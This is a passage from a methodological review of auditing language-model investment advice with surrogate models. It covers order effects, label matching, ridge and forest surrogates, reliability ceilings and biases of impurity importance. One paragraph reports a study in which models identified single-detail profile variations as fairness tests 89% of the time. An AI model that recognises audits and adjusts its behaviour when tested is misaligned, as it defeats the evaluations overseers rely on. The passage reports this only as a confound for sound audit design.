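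In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve language models to choose among five invented hotels with independently randomised ratings, prices and other attributes. They accept that real listings have correlated attributes and that their absolute recommendation rates will not carry over to live settings, but argue that the design still identifies the causal weight of each attribute.

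This is correct for the sampled population, but the weights apply to another population only if the attributes do not interact. In the earlier example, age made a 20-point difference for aggressive clients and none for conservative ones, so its average effect was 10 points when the two groups were equally common. If only one in five real clients is aggressive, the average effect among real clients is 4 points.

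Researchers can reduce the conflict by fitting a surrogate to independent profiles, checking that it also predicts the answers for realistic ones, and then calculating how much of the variation among realistic clients comes from each attribute. A simpler check is to remove the least plausible profiles and fit the surrogate again. Baig and colleagues did something similar when they excluded choices in which one hotel was plainly better or worse than another, and the effects of rating and price changed by only about 2.4 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues, who changed a single answer in the profiles of real households, did not need independent sampling, but their method measures only one attribute at a time.

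Artificial profiles may also reveal that the prompt is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed language models requests the models had received earlier and asked what the requests had been for. When the candidates were identical except for one detail, the models described the requests as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, the figure was 2%. The study did not examine implausible clients, such as a 75-year-old with a 30-year horizon, so it is unclear whether they have the same effect.

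### The order of the facts and options

After creating the profiles, the researcher has to turn each one into text, usually a list of labelled fields in a fixed order. If risk tolerance always comes first and language models give extra weight to whatever comes first, the measured importance of risk tolerance will include that extra weight. The surrogate cannot separate the two effects because the order never varies. Ross and Lo's published prompt has a placeholder for the client's details, so it does not show the order of the fields.

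There is little direct evidence on the effect of attribute order. Freedman and Toni rotated the attributes through four orders, swapped the two options and sampled each prompt three times. Across the twelve versions of a problem, pairs of answers chose the same option about 73% of the time and named the same attribute as most important 62% of the time. These figures combine the effects of order with ordinary randomness. Baig and colleagues reversed the lines of their hotel descriptions to see whether listing the guest rating first had inflated its weight, but did not report that result separately. The prompts in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of college admissions, include a statement that attribute order is arbitrary. Such an instruction does not replace varying the order, since the language model may not follow it.

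There is more evidence on the order of options, and the effect differs greatly between models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), swapping two options barely affected GPT-5.6 Terra but reversed almost half of Claude Sonnet 5's decisive choices. In the hotel study, the first hotel's advantage over the others averaged two to four percentage points across the twelve models, but was about 26 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference was within the margin of error.

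Order can also change the apparent effect of another attribute. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the effect of a person's profession on the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended strongly on presentation order. Human participants showed no such interaction.

The remedy is to randomise the order and include position as a feature in the surrogate. Baig and colleagues did this for the list of hotels, so they could compare position directly with the facts about each hotel. Position had an importance share of 4.1%, more than chain affiliation (2.0%) or the recency of reviews (1.7%).

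The order of the clients matters only if the language model can see earlier cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between patients, shuffling the cases did not clearly change how language models prioritized attributes, but removing the memory of previous cases did. Each client should therefore have a fresh conversation, as in Agliata and Hasso's audit.

### Wording, and labels that resemble the answer

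Rewording the request seems to matter less, at least for substantive decisions. Baig and colleagues used nine versions of their prompt, and across them a top guest rating had an average effect of 31.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports much greater sensitivity to wording, but for arbitrary preferences, such as those between names or numbers. When asked which of two names it would "put first", a language model overwhelmingly picked the one that came first in the alphabet. A recommendation based on a detailed client profile is closer to the hotel task, so small changes of wording are unlikely to explain a share as high as 88%.

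The wording of the attributes is a more serious concern. Ross and Lo describe risk tolerance as conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive or aggressive, and the investment industry uses the same words for portfolios. A language model can therefore recommend an "aggressive" portfolio to an "aggressive" client just by matching the words, which it cannot do with savings of $170,000 or two dependents. Some of the importance of risk tolerance might come from this label rather than from the client's willingness to take risk.

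Agliata and Hasso removed this match from the portfolio side. They still described clients as conservative, moderate or aggressive, but labelled the portfolios A, B and C and gave each one's equity share, expected return, volatility and worst past loss. Risk tolerance remained the strongest predictor in all three language models, so a repeated word cannot be the whole explanation. Time horizon was a fairly close second, whereas it was only a secondary factor in Ross and Lo's study. The two audits used different models and attributes, so the portfolio labels may not explain this difference. A cleaner test would keep everything else fixed and replace "aggressive" with a description of how the client would react to a 20% loss.

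### The menu and the form of the answer

The fixed menu of 20 products may reinforce the same association. It begins with savings accounts, money market funds and bonds, and most of the stock funds come later, so a client's place on the scale from conservative to aggressive roughly matches a place on the list. Shuffling the menu for each client would remove this match.

Long menus may be especially vulnerable to order effects. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested systems built to select one option from a list. When an answer counted as correct only if it was right in every ordering tested, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options and 55.8% with 151. Some of that increase comes from the measure, because the number of orderings equaled the number of options, which gave longer lists more chances to produce an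 error. The systems also differ from a language model that writes a whole portfolio, so the figures are a reason to test a 20-product menu but don't estimate how large the effect would be there.

The response format appears to have little effect on the results. Vohra and Ravikiran found no change when the models submitted decisions through function calls, a structured way of passing an answer to software. In the hotel study, asking for the reason before the choice shifted the effects by at most 0.8 percentage points.

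Because the percentages must sum to 100, any attribute that raises the equity allocation must lower the rest of the portfolio by the same amount. When risk tolerance is the leading feature for both equities and fixed income, the two results are partly the same, so counting the asset classes where it leads can make its dominance look more widespread than it is.

The format can also make the answers coarser than they need to be. Agliata and Hasso offered only portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in equities, so a fact that justified a change of five points would affect the answer only for clients near a boundary. In Ross and Lo's study, web search reduced the share of answers that were multiples of five from 89–97% to 63–69% in the GPT-5.4 family. Finer answers could reveal small effects that rounding had hidden, so some of the change in importance shares with search might come from less rounding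 rather than closer attention to the client. Less rounding cannot explain the large falls in FC for GPT-4o, because 96% of its percentages were still multiples of five.

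## Fitting the surrogate and judging how well it fits

Before fitting a surrogate, Ross and Lo one-hot encode the categorical attributes and standardise each numerical attribute by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A client whose savings are one standard deviation above the average then has a 1 in the savings column, whatever the unit.

Without standardising, the size of a regression weight would depend on the feature's unit. The weight on savings would be a million times larger if savings were measured in millions of dollars rather than in dollars, although the predictions would be the same. Standardising does not affect a decision tree, which depends only on whether a value is above or below a threshold.

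### Ridge regression and random forests

Ridge regression, the linear regression with a penalty on large weights, chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies every weight by $n/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of clients. With 1,000 clients and a $\lambda$ of 100, each weight shrinks by about 9%. This makes the fit to the existing clients slightly worse but often improves predictions for new ones, especially when features are correlated. The penalty also solves a problem with the columns for risk tolerance. Exactly one of the four is 1 for every client, so adding 10 to all four weights and subtracting 10 from the constant would leave every prediction unchanged. Ordinary regression cannot choose between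 these solutions, whereas ridge regression prefers the one with the smallest weights.

Each tree in a random forest divides the clients in two by a condition such as "older than 50", divides each group again, and predicts the average answer in each final group. The fitting procedure picks the split that most reduces the squared error each time. For the four clients in the first section, the squared error around the overall average was 3,700. Splitting by risk tolerance reduces it to 100 and splitting by age only to 3,600, so the tree splits by risk tolerance first. The forest fits each tree to a different random resample of the clients, often with only some of the features available at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Because a tree can split one group by age and another by savings, a forest can pick up interactions that the researcher did not think to include. It fits steady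 trends less well because it has to approximate them in steps.

Ross and Lo tried several settings of each method, kept the version with the highest five-fold cross-validated $R^2$, and refitted it to all 1,000 clients to make the importances more stable. The reported $R^2$ therefore describes surrogates fitted to 800 clients at a time, while the importances come from a surrogate fitted to all 1,000, though the difference should be small. Choosing the version with the highest score also biases the reported $R^2$ slightly upward, because a version can score highest partly by luck. A researcher can avoid this bias by measuring $R^2$ on clients who were not used to choose the version.

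Ross and Lo do not report which method predicted held-out answers better for any asset class. This would be useful to know because they calculate importance differently for the two methods, so some differences between their surrogates could come from the importance measure. The margin would also be useful, because if a forest predicts held-out answers much better than a ridge regression, the language model's rule probably contains interactions or nonlinear effects.

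### When the answer is a category

The three portfolios that Agliata and Hasso offered in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* have an order, from 30% to 90% in equities, but a linear regression would have to assume that the steps between them are equal. Agliata and Hasso instead used a proportional-odds logit, which gives each client a score $s$, a weighted sum of the features, and compares it with a cut-off $c_j$ for each boundary between portfolios:

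$$\log \frac{P(Y \ge j)}{P(Y < j)} = s - c_j$$

Here $Y$ is the recommended portfolio, numbered from 1 (conservative) to 3 (aggressive). Suppose the cut-off is 0 for the balanced portfolio and 3 for the aggressive one. A client with a score of 2 has a 12% chance of the conservative portfolio, 61% of the balanced and 27% of the aggressive. If a longer time horizon adds 1 to the score, the chances become 5%, 45% and 50%.

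In this model, a feature multiplies the odds of crossing each boundary by the same factor, about 2.7 in the example. A language model might not behave this way; age, for instance, might matter a lot for the step up to the aggressive portfolio and hardly at all for the step up from the conservative one. Agliata and Hasso checked the assumption by fitting a separate regression at each boundary and comparing the weights. It held well for GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but partly failed for Claude Opus 4.7. When they let Claude's weights differ between boundaries, the same attributes remained significant.

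Where a language model gave every conservative client the conservative portfolio, a larger weight on risk tolerance, the most important attribute, always improved the fit, so no finite weight was best. Agliata and Hasso left the weights for risk tolerance and time horizon out of their table and judged each attribute by how much the fit worsened without it. A ridge penalty would give a finite weight here, but the size of that weight would depend largely on $\lambda$.

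A logit has no ordinary $R^2$, so Agliata and Hasso report McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability of the observed answers under the fitted model, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is their probability under a model without features. The pseudo-$R^2$ is not a share of variance. For example, if there are only two portfolios, each recommended half the time, and the surrogate correctly gives one of them a 90% chance for each client, the pseudo-$R^2$ is 0.53, while the ordinary $R^2$ for the same predictions is 0.64.

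Agliata and Hasso report 0.879 for GPT 5.5, almost the same as the 0.882 that Ross and Lo report for GPT-4o's equity allocations. The two figures are not comparable, because the measures have different scales. Ross and Lo also scored predictions for held-out clients, whereas Agliata and Hasso measured fit on the same answers they used to fit the surrogate. Agliata and Hasso conclude from their figure that client attributes account for "the bulk of the variation", which is probably true but does not follow from the number.

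### What keeps R² below 1

An $R^2$ below 1 can mean that the language model's answers are partly random, that the surrogate lacks an input that affects them, or that the surrogate is too simple to capture the rule the language model follows, and $R^2$ alone does not show which.

Researchers can sometimes rule out one of these explanations. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted random forests to the scores that an automated essay marker gave for two traits on three writing tasks. The $R^2$ on held-out essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Such a marker normally gives the same essay the same score every time, so randomness is unlikely to explain the remaining 5–19% of the variance. But the marker processed the whole text, while the forests used only a list of measured features, which may have left out something that affected the score.

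Missing facts should be less of a problem in an audit of investment advice, because the researcher writes the whole profile. But a fact can still be missing if the order of the profile varies and the surrogate has no column for that order. Web search creates a similar gap, because the results can differ from client to client and the surrogate has no column for them. This may be one reason $R^2$ fell in most asset classes when Ross and Lo required GPT-4o to search.

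*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) provides evidence that a surrogate can fit worse when it is too simple. A language model and an analyst each built surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, and the analyst's had 42 terms. The longer surrogates had the higher $R^2$ for 28 of the 32 models. They did worst on neural networks, where the average $R^2$ was as low as 0.923. Access to the internal weights of two of these networks raised the average only from 0.947 to 0.951, so a surrogate built from queries alone may not fit much worse.

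A surrogate can fit poorly for more than one reason. Claude had the lowest pseudo-$R^2$ in Agliata and Hasso's audit, at 0.700. At one point they attribute this to Claude using a slightly broader set of attributes, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the regression included all nine attributes in the profile. Claude's answers were also the least consistent of the three models', and its weights differed between boundaries, so randomness and an overly simple surrogate probably both contributed.

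### How repeated queries set a ceiling

A researcher can measure the randomness by sending the same profile several times. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variance that comes from differences between clients:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{clients}}$ is the variance of the clients' average answers over many repeats, and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}$ is the variance among repeated answers for the same client. Since no surrogate can predict the random part of an answer, $\rho$ is the highest expected $R^2$ for single answers.

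If the reliability is 0.92 and the surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.88, the surrogate reproduces 0.88/0.92, or about 96%, of the variation it could reproduce. That leaves only 4% of the total variance for missing attributes and interactions. If the reliability were 0.99, the same $R^2$ would leave 11%.

Even 4% of the variance can contain an effect as large as the 10-point age difference in the first section. If equity allocations have a standard deviation of 25 points, their variance is 625. An attribute that splits the clients in half and shifts the allocation by 10 points between the halves contributes a variance of 25, which is 4% of 625.

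Averaging repeated answers raises the ceiling. With $m$ answers per client, the reliability of the average is

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For five answers and a single-answer reliability of 0.92, this is 0.98. Five answers for each of 100 clients would give a reasonable estimate of $\rho$, so the researcher need not repeat every query. If the main audit shuffles the order of the facts, the repeats should shuffle it too, or they will understate the randomness.

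Ross and Lo report no repeated queries, so the highest $R^2$ their surrogates could reach is unknown. Agliata and Hasso's reliabilities, between 0.918 and 0.967, suggest that an $R^2$ of 0.882 could be close to the maximum, but those reliabilities come from newer models choosing among only three portfolios. For asset classes where Ross and Lo's surrogates fit poorly, knowing the maximum would show whether the language model answered erratically or followed a rule that the surrogate missed.

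### Percentages that sum to 100 and end in 0 or 5

The 56 possible surrogates in Ross and Lo's study are far from independent tests, because each portfolio must sum to 100. For example, if a portfolio held only equities and bonds, the equity rule $30 + 60A - 10O$ would imply the bond rule $70 - 60A + 10O$, and the two surrogates would have the same $R^2$ and the same importances. If surrogates are fitted separately, their predicted percentages for a client also may not sum to 100.

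Because allocations must sum to 100%, a surrogate can show an effect on an asset class that the language model did not specifically adjust. Suppose one client receives 60% equities and 40% bonds. An otherwise identical client with an education goal receives 10% in a 529 plan and the rest in the same proportion, or 54% equities and 36% bonds. The equity surrogate will show that an education goal lowers equities by 6 points, even though the balance between equities and bonds has not changed. A researcher who wants to study that balance can instead predict equities as a share of equities and bonds combined, which is 60% for both clients.

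Rounding can keep $R^2$ below the ceiling even when the surrogate has every relevant fact. Repeated queries won't reveal this, because a language model that always rounds the same way looks perfectly reliable. Nearly all of Ross and Lo's percentages without web search were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five moves an answer by up to 2.5 points and typically adds a variance of about 2.1. This is negligible for equity allocations with a variance of 625, but it could account for nearly a quarter of the variance in a small asset class such as alternatives, where the variance might be 9.

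Small effects can survive rounding if clients vary enough in their other attributes to spread the unrounded allocations fairly evenly between rounding boundaries. In the earlier example, extra dependents justify two points less in equities. With an even spread, that reduction changes the rounded answer by five points for about 40% of clients and leaves it the same for the rest. The average change is still two points, which a surrogate fitted to many clients may detect. But if a language model starts from one of four fixed portfolios, one for each level of risk tolerance, a two-point adjustment might never change an answer. Rounding is therefore most likely to hide small effects in a model such as GPT-4o, whose equity allocations depend heavily on one attribute.

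### Different rules with the same fit

As Hoffman warned, even a perfect fit does not show which rule a judge follows. Psychologists have studied this problem with take-the-best, a rule Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 for choosing between two options. Someone using the rule compares the options on one fact at a time, starting with the most important, and picks the better option on the first fact where they differ.

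Suppose a language model chooses between funds described by three yes/no facts, ranked in the order low fees, broad diversification and ease of sale. Fund A has only low fees, and Fund B has the other two advantages. Take-the-best picks Fund A because of the fees. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 also picks Fund A, by 4 to 3. The two rules agree on every other pair too, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, so later facts can't reverse a decision based on an earlier one. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses this equivalence to represent take-the-best as a set of weights, each twice the next, and modifies the ridge penalty to pull a regression towards them.

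The rules can agree most of the time even if the weights fall less steeply than this. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 real datasets and compared each with a rule that stops at the first difference. In the median dataset, the two rules made the same decision for 96% of pairs when every fact was yes/no, and for 85% with the original numerical data. On average, only 17% of the linear rules for the yes/no data had weights that guaranteed agreement.

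Numerical facts make the rules easier to tell apart because two options rarely tie on a number. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, point out that take-the-best then uses only one variable. If that variable were fees, it would choose a fund charging 0.20% over one charging 0.21%, however much better diversified the second fund was, whereas a weighted sum might choose the second.

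Graded answers can also separate the rules. Suppose the language model recommends an equity percentage for clients who may be aggressive, young or high earners. A weighted sum might start at 20% and add 40 points for being aggressive, 20 for being young and 10 for being a high earner. Aggressive clients would then receive 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on age and income. Under a rule that checks the features in that order and stops at the first "yes", every aggressive client receives the same percentage. The researcher can distinguish the two rules by comparing aggressive clients who differ in age or income, provided the difference in their percentages is larger than the effects of rounding and randomness. With weights of 40, 4 and 2, rounding to the nearest five could hide much of that difference. Offering only three portfolios could hide it completely, if every aggressive client qualified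 for the one with 90% in equities. Graded answers cannot separate two formulas that return the same number for every client, as in Hoffman's example.

Choosing cases on which the rules disagree is more efficient. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, found that sensible rules gave different answers in 8–30% of the cases they examined, so most cases in a random sample are uninformative. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models design experiments to compare two theories of human choice. One of the resulting theories weights each fact by its reliability raised to a power. With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a power of 0 weights all three facts equally and a power of 1 gives an ordinary weighted sum. At powers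 of about 4 or more, the first weight exceeds the other two combined, so the choices match those of take-the-best. The supposedly different strategies are then the same rule with different powers, and the data can only narrow down the power. Random choices made it harder for the system to recover a known strategy.

A linear surrogate can fit well even when an interaction is much stronger than the one in the first section. Suppose a language model numbers the four levels of risk tolerance and the four investment timelines from 1 to 4, and recommends an equity allocation of 6% times the product of the two numbers. Moving from the shortest timeline to the longest then adds 18 points for a conservative client (from 6% to 24%) and 72 points for an aggressive one (from 24% to 96%). If all 16 combinations are equally common, a linear regression estimates that this move adds 45 points for every client,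 which is wrong by 27 points for both of these clients. Its $R^2$ is still 0.91, higher than the best figure in Ross and Lo's study. A random forest could represent this interaction, which is another reason to report how both methods performed.

Surrogates that fit about equally well can differ on which attribute matters most. Freedman and Toni fitted three to the same choices: a linear one, one with separate weights for small and large differences, and one that estimated a probability for each combination of differences. All three predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of new choices correctly, but any two of them gave different attributes as the main reason in 4–7.5% of cases, depending on the pair. Fit did help exclude poorer rules, since weighting all the attributes equally predicted only 69% of choices, and counting the attributes in favour of each option predicted 63%.

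A good fit is therefore not enough to support the claim in Ross and Lo's workshop abstract that language models "act as decision trees." A forest that predicts GPT-4o's equity allocations well shows that they vary mostly with risk tolerance, but not whether the client's other circumstances have a small effect or none.

### Agreement in prediction and in attribution

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested directly whether models that give similar answers do so for similar reasons. They use "surrogate" in a different sense, for an open language model that stands in for a closed one whose internal workings researchers cannot inspect, and they did not fit one model to the other. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text, and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They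 then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed, which they call the sentence's attribution.

Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for attributions. The figure for attributions fell to 0.168 when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences. Randomness does not explain the gap between answers and attributions, because repeated runs put the ceiling for attributions at 0.913 or higher. Two models can therefore agree on most answers and still differ considerably in which parts of the text affect those answers.

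Much of the agreement in answers came from the easy contrast between questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". Among the "yes" questions alone, median agreement was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. Among the "no" questions, it was 0.407 for answers and 0.429 for attributions. On questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was much higher for attributions than for answers. Attributions therefore do not always agree less than answers, but one kind of agreement does not imply the other.

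Risk tolerance may play the same role in an audit of investment advice as the correct answer does here. A surrogate can achieve a high $R^2$ by predicting the large difference between conservative and aggressive clients, even if it predicts the differences within each group poorly. In the example with four clients, the surrogate without age had an $R^2$ of 0.97 overall and 0 among clients with the same risk tolerance. Suppose that in a larger audit, the average for each level of risk tolerance accounts for 80% of the variance and the surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.88. The surrogate then explains only 8 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 40% of the variation among clients with the same risk tolerance. Ross and Lo could calculate this figure from their existing data to show how far to trust the small importances of age, income and timeline.

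A dominant influence is easier to identify. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions with the strongest support from a single sentence, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time.

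## Feature importance from impurity decrease in random forests

Ross and Lo measured importance by impurity decrease whenever their surrogate was a random forest. This measure scores each feature by how much the trees' splits on it reduce variance. Researchers use it widely, partly because most software calculates it while building the forest. Its biases may affect only some of Ross and Lo's results, since their surrogates for other asset classes may have been ridge regressions.

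### From one split to an importance share

The impurity of a group of clients is the variance of their recommended percentages. When a tree splits a group $t$ of $n_t$ clients into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, the impurity decrease is

$$\Delta(t) = V(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}V(L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}V(R)$$

where $V$ is the variance within a group. A split near the bottom of the tree affects only a few clients, so the formula for importance weights each decrease by the fraction of all $n$ clients in the group. The importance of feature $j$ is the sum over all splits on that feature, averaged over the $B$ trees in the forest:

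$$I_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{T}\;\sum_{t \,\in\, T \text{ split on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t)$$

The four clients in the first section received 30%, 20%, 90% and 80% in equities, and these allocations have a variance of 925. Splitting the clients by risk tolerance leaves two groups with a variance of 25 each, so the importance of risk tolerance is 925 − 25 = 900. The tree then splits each group by age, which removes the remaining 25 from each. Each group contains half the clients, so the importance of age is ½ × 25 + ½ × 25 = 25. As shares of total importance, risk tolerance has 900/925 = 97.3% and age has 25/925 = 2.7%.

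Age still moves every client's allocation by 10 points, a sixth of the effect of risk tolerance. Its importance is only a thirty-sixth as large because variance depends on the square of the effect. Shares based on regression coefficients would keep the ratio at six to one. An attribute can therefore affect every client's allocation and still have a small share of the impurity decrease. The measure also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so it would be the same if the language model gave more equities to conservative clients than to aggressive ones.

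### When the measure has a clean meaning

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that impurity decrease estimates a well-defined quantity when the features are independent, the rule is additive, and the trees stop growing while each group still contains many cases. A rule is additive if each answer is a sum of separate effects $m_j(x_j)$ plus noise. Under these conditions, the importance of feature $j$ approaches the variance of its own effect, $V[m_j(x_j)]$, and the order of the splits makes no difference. For example, if the tree had split the four clients by age first, it would have removed 25 and then 900.

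For a linear effect, this variance is the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature. Halving the range of ages in the profiles would therefore cut the importance of age to a quarter, even if the language model stayed the same.

When attributes interact, their importance depends on the order of the splits. In the first section's example of an interaction, both conservative clients received 25%, the aggressive young client 95% and the aggressive old client 75%, for a total variance of 950. If a tree splits by risk tolerance first, 900 of the variance is attributed to risk tolerance and 50 to age. If it splits by age first, 25 is attributed to age and 925 to risk tolerance. Age's share is therefore 5.3% in the first tree and 2.6% in the second, although both trees make the same predictions. The shares differ because the interaction accounts for 25 of the variance, which is attributed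 to whichever attribute the tree splits by second.

Scornet found the same effect for a rule that multiplies two interchangeable inputs. After two rounds of splits, the input the tree split on second had 25% more importance than the other. Averaging many trees evens this out when the two inputs are equally strong. But if risk tolerance is much stronger than age, most trees will split on risk tolerance first and count the interaction towards age's importance, which slightly lowers risk tolerance's share.

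When features are correlated, their importance as a group is clearer than how it divides among them. Scornet analysed a rule that adds two inputs with equal weights. When their correlation is 0.75, one tree can assign 93% of their joint importance to the first input, while another assigns 93% to the second. A forest should average these to about half each. The joint importance is also 75% larger than it would be for independent inputs, because the two effects reinforce each other. If Ross and Lo computed liquid assets from savings and debt, the wealth features as a group could gain importance at the expense of risk tolerance, even if each one looked minor.

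### The advantage of features with many distinct values

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested whether random forests are biased toward some types of feature. They simulated 120 cases with a yes/no outcome and five features, one continuous and four categorical with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first set of 1,000 runs, no feature affected the outcome, so all five should have had equal importance. Impurity decrease was strongly biased toward the continuous feature and the features with many categories.

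Strobl and colleagues then made the outcome depend on the two-category feature. In their strongest version, the probability of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. The feature's average importance rose only slightly, and it still could not be identified from impurity decrease as the one that affected the outcome.

The bias arises because a tree tries every possible split and keeps the one that decreases impurity the most. A feature with two categories allows one split, an unordered feature with four categories allows seven, and a continuous feature with 120 distinct values allows 119. The more splits a feature allows, the more likely one of them is to produce a large decrease by chance.

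In Ross and Lo's data, each one-hot column for risk tolerance allows only one split, while age has 11 values and allows 10 splits, and savings has 15 values and allows 14. The bias therefore lowers risk tolerance's share of the importance, though probably by less than if age and savings were continuous. Liquid assets and the savings rate might have a larger advantage, because they are computed from several other entries and can take many more values.

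### Deep trees that fit noise

Extra splits are most useful to a tree when the answers contain randomness that it can fit. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, derived the result for answers of the form

$$y = f(x) + g(z) + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is continuous, $z$ has two values, $\varepsilon$ is noise and all three are independent. They assumed that $z$ is strong enough for the trees to split on it first, and that the trees keep growing until no variance remains in any final group. As the number of cases increases, the importance shares approach

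$$\text{share of } z \to \frac{V[g(z)]}{V[y]} \qquad \text{share of } x \to \frac{V[f(x)] + V[\varepsilon]}{V[y]}$$

so $x$ receives credit for all of the noise. In their example, $x$, $z$ and the noise each contribute a variance of 1. The two features matter equally, but $x$ gets two-thirds of the importance and $z$ one-third. Once a tree has split on $z$, every client in a group has the same value of $z$, and only $x$ can separate them further.

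Noise should also lower risk tolerance's share of the importance. Risk tolerance has only four levels, so after at most three splits on it, every case in a group has the same level. The tree then has to fit the remaining randomness with age, savings and the other features.

Irrelevant features can receive this credit as easily as relevant ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that the expected total importance of irrelevant features is at most

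$$C\,\frac{d \log(np)}{m}$$

where $d$ is the maximum depth of the trees, $n$ the number of cases, $p$ the number of features, $m$ the minimum number of cases in a final group and $C$ a constant. Deep trees with small final groups are therefore the most vulnerable. In the extreme case, where no feature matters and every final group contains one case, the irrelevant features receive the entire variance of the answers.

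Li and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases with 50 features, of which five were relevant. The features had between 2 and 51 distinct values, and the relevant ones were always among the ten with the fewest. With numerical outcomes and final groups as small as one case, a relevant feature had higher importance than an irrelevant one only 9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Requiring at least 100 cases in each final group raised this to 40%. The test was extreme because the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal. Most of the variance in GPT-4o's equity allocations is predictable, so the distortion there should be far smaller.

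Scornet concludes that researchers should never use impurity decrease from fully grown trees. Ross and Lo do not report the depth of their trees. They chose the settings that best predicted held-out clients, which may have favoured larger final groups of clients. But they calculated importance on the same clients they used to fit the forest.

The leading feature's share of importance is close to the surrogate's $R^2$ for GPT-4o's equity allocations (88.2% and 0.882), for tax-advantaged accounts (83.8% and 0.843) and for cash (82.4% and 0.827). One such match could easily be a coincidence, but the three together look like what fully grown trees would produce. Fully grown trees remove nearly all the variance among the clients they were fitted to, so a share of 88.2% would mean that risk tolerance accounts for about 88.2% of the total variance in equities. If the whole surrogate predicts no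 more than that for new clients, the other features add almost nothing, and most of their 11.8% share is noise.

On this reading, GPT-4o relies on risk tolerance for equities even more heavily than an FC of 0.780 suggests. The evidence is indirect, because fitting noise also lowers a deep forest's held-out accuracy, which could hide a small real contribution from age or income. Still, impurity importance is biased toward features with many distinct values and gives credit for fitting noise, and both effects lower risk tolerance's share. A high share is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model relies on risk tolerance, but noisy answers could also produce a low one.

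### Noise as an explanation for the web-search result

Noisier answers alone could have lowered GPT-4o's FC with web search. Suppose a language model bases its equity allocations only on risk tolerance, which contributes a variance of 900, and random differences between answers add 100. With fully grown trees, risk tolerance receives 90% of the total importance. If web search raises the random variance to 400, that share falls to 900/1,300, or 69%. If the rest is spread thinly over other features, FC drops from about 0.81 to 0.48, although the language model still uses only risk tolerance.

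The highest possible $R^2$ also falls in this example, from 0.90 to 0.69. The surrogate has access to the same profile facts as the language model, so broader use of the profile, which is Ross and Lo's explanation, would lower $R^2$ only if the language model combined those facts in ways the surrogate could not capture.

Ross and Lo could check the noise explanation by comparing $R^2$ with the leading share. If the trees are fully grown and only the noise changed, the two should fall roughly together.

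| GPT-4o surrogate | Leading share without search | Leading share with search | $R^2$ without search | Approximate $R^2$ with search if only noise increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.882 | 0.81 |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | 83.8% | 60.7% | 0.843 | 0.61 |
| Cash and savings | 82.4% | 42.1% | 0.827 | 0.42 |

Ross and Lo do not report how much $R^2$ fell. If $R^2$ is still 0.70 for cash, noise cannot account for most of the drop in risk tolerance's share. If it is close to 0.42, there is little reason to believe GPT-4o used more of the profile.

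In the GPT-5.4 family, web search gave four surrogates a leading feature they did not have before, and in each case it was liquid assets or the savings rate. All four surrogates were for alternatives or target-date funds, and no leading share was above about 20%. If these two features have many distinct values, noisy trees would assign them the most importance. Search results about interest rates and market conditions could also have led the language models to give liquidity more weight.

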